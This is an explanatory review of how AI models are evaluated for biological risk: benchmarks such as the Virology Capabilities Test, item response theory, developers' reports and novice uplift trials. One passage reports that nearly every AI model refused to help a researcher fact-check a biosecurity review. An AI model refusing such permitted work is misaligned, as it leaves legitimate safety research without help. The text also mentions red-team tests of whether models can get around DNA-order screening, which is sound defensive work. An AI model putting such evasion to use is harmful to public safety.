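# Socio-technical and model-centric evaluation of AI for biosafety and governance

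## Models, systems and institutions: what can be evaluated

Artificial intelligence now helps people plan, interpret and sometimes carry out biological research, and the same help could contribute to a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Evaluators judge that risk in two broad ways. Model-centric evaluation assesses an AI model's properties, such as its knowledge, skills and refusals, regardless of where it is used. Socio-technical evaluation assesses the model together with its users and the surrounding institutions and society. Most published safety evaluation is model-centric, and much of the disagreement is about how far its results apply in real settings.

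Suppose two laboratories use the same model to help plan experiments on the same pathogen. The first, at a well-run university, has a biosafety officer who checks that staff handle dangerous material properly, a committee that reads proposals before work starts, and a colleague nearby who has done the procedure before. The second is short of money and staff and has no biosafety officer. If the model gives a fluent answer that understates the containment the work needs, somebody at the university will probably notice. In the second laboratory, the model may be the only source anyone consulted. The model's test scores are the same in both laboratories, but the risk is greater in the second.

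The two laboratories are invented, but surveys of real ones find similar gaps. *Implementation of the laboratory strategic framework to strengthen health laboratory services*, which covers the Eastern Mediterranean, reports that only six member states (29%) had appointed safety officers in both public and private laboratories, and that 12 (57%) had basic safety equipment for all laboratory workers. Laboratories can also differ within a country. In Kyrgyzstan, according to *Assessment and optimization plan for enhancing public medical laboratory services*, the national laboratories that handle high-risk pathogens apply international standards, while most routine ones lack basic measures. Common problems include missing access controls and no inventory of hazardous materials. Both surveys cover medical laboratories and do not address AI, but a model sold worldwide will be used in laboratories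 like these.

### From the model to the institution

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, into something people can use.

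One model can sit inside several systems. It might answer questions in a chat window behind a filter that blocks certain topics, reach programmers through an interface with no filter, or drive an agent, a system that plans and takes actions over many steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes agents that may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole workflow, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. These include biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. A test of the chat model alone would miss most of what such an agent can do. Smaller differences between systems also matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output is affected by how a person reaches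 it and whether it can search the web.

A deployment is a system in use. Its context consists of who uses the model, for what, with which tools and safeguards, and under whose supervision. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, such as refusal training, a filter or an access rule. Institutions are the organisations that supervise the work or set its rules, such as the laboratory, its university or company, a funder or a regulator. They exist before the model is introduced, and an evaluator can assess them without running it.

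Researchers use the word "system" differently, which causes confusion. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for a model in an application context. Other researchers, including the Google DeepMind group whose framework appears below, use it for a trained model with or without filters. Anyone comparing two evaluations should first check which of these objects each team tested.

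### Accidents as well as attacks

Biosafety means preventing accidents, errors and other unintended harm from biological work. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse and deliberate release of biological materials or knowledge. Assessments of AI have mostly concerned biosecurity, particularly whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues for paying more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI expands what people can attempt and increases the number who attempt it. Some newcomers will be gray zone actors, who work with dangerous materials at the margins of safety rules but without clear harmful intent.

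Accidents are frequent and usually minor, while attacks are rare but can be far worse, so GovAI does not base its case on ranking one above the other. It argues partly that the remedies overlap. Tracking dangerous materials makes theft harder and also keeps untrained people away from them. Near-miss reporting, a biosafety measure, can expose work done outside the required protocols. GovAI treats biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence and explicitly not as a substitute for measures against catastrophic misuse. It is reasonable to expect AI to raise the number of accidents, but no one has yet counted the increase.

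### How evaluators test a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In red-teaming, also known as adversarial testing, people or automated tools probe a model for ways to make it fail or misbehave. A capability threshold is a rule for interpreting test results. It sets in advance the level of ability at which a developer or regulator intends to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying release.

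The line between model-centric and socio-technical evaluation is blurry in places. A red-teaming exercise that records only what the model produced measures the model, but it begins to measure what a user can do with the model once the red-teamer also records how long the task took and where they got stuck.

### Three layers of context

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to organise these evaluations, and it draws on safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to examine each component or process step for ways it could fail, then treat the combined results as a measure of the whole system's safety. This method works for constrained processes but works badly where software and people interact with great freedom, because their interaction can cause harm even when every part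 functions as intended.

The framework has three layers, each adding context. Capability evaluation covers the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation covers whether the system works for the people who use it and how it affects them. Systemic impact evaluation covers the system's effects on the larger structures around it, such as an economy, a public institution or the natural environment.

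One of their examples is dangerous biological information. At the capability layer, an evaluator tests whether the model can output it. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator can measure how likely people are to make a dangerous compound unintentionally by following the system's instructions, for instance while using it as a laboratory assistant, and how hard it is for someone to apply such a capability on purpose. At the systemic layer, the evaluator models how a new biohazard made with that information might spread.

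The laboratory-assistant example is very close to the case of the two laboratories, but the officer and the committee that separate those laboratories are features of an institution. The outermost, systemic layer is not limited to national or global effects. Weidinger and colleagues also include effects on small local systems, such as care in a clinic, so a laboratory presumably belongs there too.

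Evaluators can start work on all three layers before release, though at the outer layer they have to rely on forecasts and on experience with comparable technologies. The layers are not ranked, and evaluators need not work through them in order.

In practice, few evaluations addressed the outer two layers. The group collected the safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of them concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the review to December 2023, covering more than 200 evaluations, and again found that most were model-centric. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which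 cites this review, gives under 6% for human interaction and under 10% for broader context, reversing the order of the two small shares. The collection may have changed, or someone may have swapped the labels. In either case, more than four-fifths of the evaluations covered only the model. The collection spans every kind of harm, from stereotyping to carbon emissions, so it reflects AI safety in general and applies only loosely to biology.

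Rauh and colleagues say the imbalance exists partly because AI practitioners know and favour automated benchmarks. Limited access probably contributes too, since outsiders can send questions to a proprietary model but usually cannot inspect its training data or filters.

By 2026 this had shifted somewhat, mostly at the human interaction layer. Some AI developers now run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, and some of those studies test people on planning biological attacks. Evaluation of institutions has changed less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous and audits of organisational safety as not common. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that when safety evaluations do include people, they typically have them rate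 the model's answers and don't measure what those people could do with the answers.

Benchmarks also take little account of context. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only predefined, known risks and 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges. Their review covered only benchmarks, so it cannot show whether other kinds of study have become more common. Companies may also be doing some contextual evaluation out of public view. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed industry participants who said that their own safety evaluations draw on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. This is only weak evidence, because the study had five interviewees, none of whom specialised in biology.

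### What to look for in a deployment setting

"Context" is a vague thing to evaluate. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025), an essay by a University of Antwerp researcher, divides it into four features that can amplify or reduce the risk from a given model.

Incentives matter because a technically sound model can still do harm in an organisation that rewards the wrong things. A laboratory that depends on fast results, for example, has a reason to skip a review. Readiness covers legal protections, secure technical infrastructure, staff who understand AI, and the capacity to detect and absorb harm. Terren contrasts a multinational that has in-house lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that can barely oversee the off-the-shelf tool it has bought. The European Union's AI Act puts both in the same risk class. Accountability means clear lines of responsibility, ways to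 challenge a decision, and some visibility of who benefits and who bears the risk. Adaptive oversight means watching real outcomes and changing the rules when something unforeseen happens. Terren criticises the AI Act for leaving monitoring after release mainly to the AI's provider, and for focusing that monitoring more on technical faults and serious incidents than on slow or systemic harm.

The essay's examples are hiring tools and social media feeds, which apply only partly to biology. A rejected job applicant at least knows there was a decision to contest, whereas people who live near a laboratory bear the risk of an escape without ever seeing the decision that exposed them to it. The essay also gives no scale for measuring the four features, so an evaluator who adopts them still has to find indicators.

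Such indicators exist at least for readiness, because public health bodies were scoring laboratories long before AI became a concern. Burkina Faso assessed its laboratory system with a biosafety and biosecurity checklist, and *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso* reports that the general score rose from 25% to 45% in a year. This score does not count accidents, but it shows that an institution can be measured repeatedly.

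An evaluator who records only whether a laboratory has a biosafety officer, the role missing in the opening case, could misjudge both laboratories that have one and laboratories that don't. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* surveyed people from laboratories in countries that receive US AIDS funding, before and after a safety course. Respondents whose laboratory had an officer gave about the same share of positive answers about safety practice as those without one (50% against 46% before the course, and 85% against 77% after it). A safety committee seemed to matter more. The share of positive answers rose from 27% to 82% among respondents whose laboratories set up a committee after the course, and from 30% to 63% among those whose laboratories never had one. However, the groups are small (only nine respondents in the last), the answers are self-reports, and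 a laboratory that forms a committee probably has better management to begin with.

### Why testing starts with the model

Developers and regulators still have good reasons to begin with the model. A developer with a finished model and three weeks until launch can run a benchmark overnight, rerun it after changing a filter, and compare the result with that of last year's model, but it cannot visit the laboratories that will use the model, most of which have not signed up yet. Weidinger and colleagues, who want much more than benchmarks, grant that benchmarks are comparatively cheap and quick, should give the same result when repeated, and allow comparison between models. Reuel and colleagues add that the makers of base models often don't know enough about particular applications to evaluate a model in context. Regulators like a common measure for similar reasons, and the AI Act uses benchmarks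 to help identify models that pose systemic risk.

Timing is the most important reason to evaluate models before release. Problems are easier to fix when developers find them early, and for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the period before release may be the only chance to fix them. After release, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Evaluators who wait to study real deployments of such a model will learn a lot, but by then very few decisions about it will remain.

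A negative result from a model evaluation can also cover every context at once, because a model that truly cannot help with a dangerous task cannot help an attacker with it in any laboratory, well run or not. Visiting laboratories could not establish this, however many were visited. But such a negative result is hard to get. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

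Repeatability and comparability also have limits. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined five safety benchmarks with different ways of running and scoring them. Scoring choices affected the results more than the choice of questions did, and the rankings of mid-ranked models were unstable. A comparison with last year's model is therefore valid only if the developer kept the procedure fixed and recorded it: the version tested, the tools available, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and what counted as success.

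In medicine, drug makers test in stages before approval, and regulators keep monitoring afterwards because some effects appear only in wide use. The trials are still worthwhile when monitoring later finds an effect they missed. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues give the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US database helped to reveal it, and health authorities then adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

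### The decision, who takes it, and the harm in view

A technically excellent evaluation can still serve no purpose. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that it is generally unclear what follows from a good or bad safety score, beyond letting a company say that its product is fine. Naming the decision before choosing the method avoids this. A developer may be deciding whether to release a model, or whether to admit a particular laboratory to managed access, in which only users who have passed a check get the riskier capabilities. GovAI proposes making biosafety certification a condition of that access, and no test of the model provides information about whether a laboratory deserves certification.

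Which findings are usable depends on who makes the decision. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter. A laboratory head can do neither, but can decide who uses the system and require a second person to sign off its protocols. A health ministry can pay for inspectors. Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for evaluating capability to model developers, human interaction to the companies that build applications, and systemic impact to governments and other third parties, though these responsibilities overlap considerably. Their scheme does not single out the organisation that adopts the tool. This omission matters in biology because the adopting laboratory controls most of what differed between the two laboratories in the opening case.

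Whether a result is good or bad can depend on which harm is being considered. A high score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is bad news for someone worried about attacks, because a malicious user would get the same good advice. It may be good news for someone worried about accidents, since a beginner who asks will usually get the right answer, although good advice may also tempt beginners into work they should not attempt. A model with a low score gives an attacker little help but puts a technician who trusts it in more danger. Similarly, a model that declines every question about a dangerous pathogen will look safe on a misuse benchmark, but the technician in the second laboratory, who has no officer to ask, will have to guess.

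## Reading the results of biological tests on models

Developers usually report a model's biological ability as a percentage. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how the test's makers chose the questions and marked the answers, and whom they compared the model with. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good example because several large developers use it and its makers have scored models released since 2023.

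### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the test in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped to develop its 322 questions, many of which came from niche problems in their own experiments. Typically, a question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and the model has to work out why. The questions concern dual-use methods, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. Many draw on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and written instructions do not fully convey.

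SecureBio built the VCT around methods, but it also has a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on particular pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* for testing capabilities rather than working from lists of pathogens, because a list misses new threats and can make people feel safer than they are. They are writing about models trained on biological data, but their argument seems to apply to chatbots too.

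Each VCT question offers four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model called Beam, sets out the marking rule. If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected, and N is the number of questions, then

accuracy = (number of questions for which Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ) ÷ N

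An answer that misses one correct statement or includes one wrong one gets no credit, so scores understate what the test-taker knows. If every question had five statements and a person judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, that person would get 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions right. Someone who judged 90% of the statements correctly would score 59%. Real questions vary in how many statements they have, and the judgements within one question are surely related, but a moderate gain in knowledge can still produce a large jump in the score.

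*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) cites a result from the test's developers that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Each expert answered only part of the test, so the developers also report the share of experts that a model outperformed. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 95% of them, which drew wide attention. GPT-4o, released about a year earlier, had outperformed 53%.

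Models have since scored well above that result. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an online tracker, lists o3 at 44% and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 48%. SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and no expert in the comparison had outscored it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model in June. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives about 61%, both on the original test and on VCT-v2, a revision that is harder to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other knowledge tests, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological capability overall. Open-weight models are not far behind. On the 107 text-only questions of VCT-v2, where experts scored 21.1%, Reflection AI measured 56.4% for GLM-5.2 and 52% for Beam.

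These figures are not strictly comparable. SecureBio's latest scores leave out the questions a model refused, whereas Reflection AI counts a refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer. Leaving refusals out gives a better idea of what a model knows, but the remaining questions may be unrepresentative. Claude Opus 4, for example, beat GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test after refusing over 90% of it. Counting refusals as errors can understate what a model knows. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards. Formatting can also change a score. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the marking software then treated the answers as missing.

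Small differences between models' scores mean little. Beam came first among 13 open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with 61%, and the next four models all scored 60% or slightly more. If the test's 100 questions are a sample of those that experts might have written, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Saturation, and the tasks that still separate models

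A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, found that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks by mid-2025. The VCT was the main exception. A score of 61% leaves room for improvement, but the comparison with experts can no longer register it, because a model that already outperforms everyone in the comparison group cannot raise its percentile by scoring another ten points.

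An average score can also hide where models are improving. To look for this, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND, used item response theory, a method long used in educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from a table of which models passed which tasks. A task that only the best models pass is probably hard, and a model that passes hard tasks is probably able. Software adjusts both sets of estimates until they fit the table as closely as possible.

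In a common version of the method, the chance that a model passes a task is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. For multiple-choice tasks, researchers may add a floor for lucky guesses, as in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). The amount a task reveals about a model, called its information, is a²P(1 − P) when there is no floor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) puts the most informative point where the model has roughly even odds of passing.

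Here is an invented example with two tasks, both with a = 2, and two models.

| Task | Difficulty (b) | Older model passes (θ = 1) | Newer model passes (θ = 2) | Information about the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 98% | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| Hard | 2 | 12% | 50% | 1.00 |

We learn about a hundred times as much about the newer model from the hard task as from the easy one. On a benchmark with nine tasks like the easy one and one like the hard one, the older model would average about 90% and the newer one about 95%. The newer model is four times as likely to pass the hard task, but most readers would conclude from these averages that the benchmark is saturated and little has changed.

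Ellison and colleagues found a similar pattern in real results. Many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but some still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, be relevant to real-world risk. The team judged this relevance from its own classification of the tasks. Item response theory can identify tasks on which models differ, but it can't establish that passing them would bring anyone closer to causing harm.

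The method also works poorly when few models have taken the test. If all the stronger models happen to pass a task and all the weaker ones fail it, the estimate of the task's discrimination keeps growing and never settles on a value. A reader without the statistics can still ask for results task by task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses a simple rule that suits such results, counting a task as saturated if the three most capable models of the previous half-year all got it right.

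### What reviewers made of the earlier evidence

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the evidence available at the end of 2024 and concluded that it did not support the popular alarm. In the earliest study they discuss, researchers gave chatbots to small groups of students and reported that the models could widen access to dangerous agents, but did not check what the students could have found online. Later studies made that comparison. RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100) found no statistically significant benefit from adding a language model to internet access. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the sample size. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three later studies.

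These criticisms were fair, but they are better evidence that an effect has not been shown than that none exists. A study of 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The models tested are also long out of date (OpenAI used GPT-4). Later work has filled some of these gaps. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices several models over extended periods for computer-based (in silico) tasks.

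Peppin and colleagues recommended shifting attention from general-purpose models to AI built specifically for biology, which they considered brittle in 2024. That recommendation has aged badly, because the distinction matters less now that general-purpose models can rebuild such tools. When SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce published biological AI tools from their scientific papers, the model recovered on average 82% of the originals' performance. Peppin and colleagues' main objection is still sound, however. Obtaining information is an early step towards an attack, and they knew of no study connecting better access to information with the later steps.

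Ho and Berg's June 2025 review covered eight AI developers. Public benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. The quality of these benchmarks varied. ProtocolQA, for instance, asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative because it targets practical knowledge of virology.

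Ho and Berg could say little about most of the other evaluations because developers had published so few details. Anthropic, for example, set its threshold for significant additional risk in one planning trial at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Ho and Berg knew of no publications on the subject from four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

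Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not rule it out either. They also complained that outsiders rarely knew how one developer's model performed on another's tests, except on saturated public benchmarks. That part of their review is now out of date, because Reflection AI has since run the same four knowledge tests on 13 open models, including models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

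### From a score to harm

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews research on benchmarks, human trials, safeguards and DNA screening. Its main theme is how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. One way to see this gap is to list every inference between a test score and a death, along with what must be true for each to hold.

| Inference | Assumption | Evidence that would test it |
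|---|---|---|
| A high score means help for a real user | The user asks good questions, recognises a good answer, and could not easily have found it elsewhere | Trials comparing people with and without the model |
| Help leads to completed work | Missing knowledge was the obstacle, and the user has the equipment, materials, time and manual skill | Trials in a wet lab, where people work with living material |
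| Completed work leads to a release | Someone intends a release or containment fails, and nobody stops it in time | Accident records, security assessments, audits of laboratories |
| A release leads to serious harm | The agent survives, reaches people and spreads or injures faster than health services can respond | Outbreak models, records of past responses |

A benchmark gives direct evidence for only the first inference, and even there, real users may ask worse questions than a virologist would write for the test. A model can also score well with an answer of little practical use. Sellers of made-to-order DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tests whether models can get around such screening. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a record on this test, using a method that SecureBio says would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out.

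Developers have begun to test later steps in the chain. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. This is closer to completed work than answering written questions is. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which is one of the things the second row of the table leaves open. OpenAI has also not yet decided what result would be concerning.

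Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about which of these steps is the real obstacle. AI Frontiers argues that it is knowledge, because only a few hundred people come from top virology programmes, and giving their skills to hundreds of millions of chatbot users raises the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. Peppin and colleagues emphasise materials, equipment and training, and cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The AI Frontiers calculation seems hasty, because it assumes the first two inferences by counting every chatbot user as having a virologist's skills.

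Ho and Berg complicate both positions by pointing out that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory, and that expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. For someone with a laboratory and some training, the remaining obstacle may be knowledge. High VCT scores therefore raise more concern about this group than about complete beginners.

The risk of accidents depends on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A model that scores 61% on the VCT got something wrong on 39% of the questions it answered. The score does not show whether those mistakes were harmless omissions or errors that could hurt someone following the advice.

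### What to ask of a developer's report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its criteria can be put as questions:

1. What capability does the test measure, and which threat is it relevant to? What result would establish or rule out a capability of concern? Does the report show a sample question and response?
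2. How many questions are there, of what type, and how did the evaluators mark them? Who wrote the marking criteria, and who checked them? If people did the marking, who were they and how often did they agree? If a model did it, which one, and did anyone compare its marks with those of people or other models?
3. Exactly which version of the model did the evaluators test, with which safeguards switched on, and how did they try to get its best performance?
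4. What were the average or best scores, how uncertain are they, how many times did the evaluators run the test, and what happened under other conditions?
5. Who were the people in the comparison group, how did the evaluators recruit them, and how did their test differ from the model's? If there was no such group, why not, and what is the alternative comparison?
6. What does the developer conclude, and from which results? What finding would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer say so in advance? How does it expect models to perform in the near future? How long did staff have to interpret the results before release, and did anyone disagree?

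The third group of questions matters most when a model scores low. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not try hard enough, or that a safeguard blocked the answers. If a developer reports only results with safeguards on, the model may look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets around the safeguards.

Readers should ask specifically whether models marked the answers, because this practice is spreading. Reflection AI used a jury of three models to mark the open-ended answers in one of its biology tests. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, concluded that its own automated marker needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure it worked. Readers should also check whether a familiar name still refers to the same test. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice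 format of ProtocolQA with open-ended questions when it tested o3. That probably made the test more realistic, but the scores are no longer comparable with the published ones.

When an answer would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Developers mostly decide how much to disclose. The standard also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could fully answer every question about a test that measures nothing important.

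### What low and high scores justify

A low score can support a decision to release a model without extra biological safeguards, provided the test was hard and relevant, the model's safeguards were off during testing, and the testers seriously tried to get good answers. Ho and Berg regard poor performance as a good sign that a model adds little to the risk of an attack. This conclusion does not cover accidents. It applies to the version and tools tested, and may no longer hold if someone connects the model to better software.

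If a model gets a high score, its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the knowledge to help. The score also gives the developer a reason to pay for slower and more expensive tests, above all trials with human users, and to restrict the riskiest capabilities until the results are in. A high score on its own does not support the claim that an amateur with the model could make a weapon.

There is a good case for acting before those results arrive. AI Frontiers points out that safeguards take months to build, because developers have to decide what a model should refuse, collect examples, then train and test the filters. If that work starts only when someone has proved the danger, the public will have the capability while the safeguards are being built. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, makes the same case for a layered system of defence, after scientists used AI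 to produce novel viruses. No one should wait for proof of the last inferences in the chain, because it could come only from an actual release.

Anthropic followed this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model could substantially help someone make a weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. Ho and Berg had doubts about the tests but thought the decision was largely justified.

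Precaution causes problems, including for people working to reduce the risk. When Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity benchmarks, nearly every model he tried refused, so he checked them by hand. This supports keeping restrictions narrow and exempting users whom the developer has vetted. It is a weaker reason to delay restrictions until the trials are done, because a developer that hosts its own model can loosen a filter within days if the results are reassuring.

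Open-weight developers such as Reflection AI have no such second chance. Its model Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only VCT-v2, yet the company rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", partly because comparable open models already existed. The comparison is accurate, since GLM-5.2 scored higher and anyone can download it. But if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and open models could become far more capable without any release being judged to increase risk materially.

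## Testing people who use the model

Uplift trials test whether a model would help a real user, which benchmarks don't establish. Evaluators give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare how both groups do on the same tasks. Two studies of novices published in 2026 had results that seem to conflict. In one, AI more than tripled the accuracy of people working at a computer. In the other, people with AI were no more likely than people without it to complete a series of laboratory tasks.

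### How a trial works

Random assignment spreads talent and motivation about evenly across the groups. The control group can usually use the internet but not AI, which takes some effort to arrange now that search engines show AI-written summaries above their results.

The choice of participants determines whom the result applies to. Most trials use novices, partly out of fear that AI will give dangerous skills to people who have none, and partly because they are easy to recruit. Evaluators also have to decide how much practice with AI participants should have, since the help they get from a model depends on what they ask it.

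No ethics board would let participants make a weapon, so the tasks are harmless stand-ins that call for similar skills. The team should choose an outcome that an assessor can check, and register it publicly before seeing any data. Otherwise the team could pick whichever measure came out best. Participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect their effort or confidence, but assessors don't need to know who had one.

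A trial with safeguards off measures how much the model itself could help, so a developer should run one when deciding whether the model needs safeguards. To check whether its safeguards work, the developer has to run the trial with them on, which measures the help that users get from the product as sold.

The two 2026 studies made different choices on nearly all of these points. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the laboratory trial, run by the research non-profit Active Site, as the largest and longest of its type.

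| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 biology novices: 10 from non-STEM backgrounds, 47 with STEM backgrounds and programming experience | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| Assignment | The 10 alternated between AI and internet only; each of the 47 had one or the other | Random, by an independent statistician |
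| Tasks | Questions and coding exercises from eight test sets | Five hands-on laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Safeguards | On | Safety filters off |
| Main outcome | Accuracy | Completion of three core tasks |

### Novices at a computer

In the computer-based study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times what it was without AI. The study reports a somewhat larger figure, 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), because it uses an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so novices without AI had odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or about 18%. This differs from the study's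 "over 17%" because of rounding. The effect is large, and even the bottom of the interval would mean a rise from 5% to about 12%.

Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight test sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28%, against 5% for those without AI and 22% for expert virologists. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41%, against 31% for the experts, though the experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology. The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each task on these tests while the experts had 15 to 30. But time alone did not help much, since the novices without AI had the same 90 minutes and scored only 5% on the virology test.

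The exception was a long virology design exercise, on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI had less to add because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. This is plausible, since uplift depends on what the control group already has. But the participants' instructions for this exercise were also missing a required section by mistake, so little can be concluded from the result.

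Novices using AI often did worse than the AI alone. On the molecular biology test, models scored 49% alone and 25% when novices used them. Many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. Instead, 83% of participants tried to check the model's answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when two models gave different answers. On one general test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%, but a few participants had found questions from the test online.

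The novices would have scored higher here if they had trusted the models more, because the models' answers were usually better than their own. But trusting models more is a bad general rule for a laboratory, where acting on a wrong answer can hurt someone. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. When they reported being completely certain, people with AI scored only about 45% and people without it scored about 35%, but AI users also felt more confident overall.

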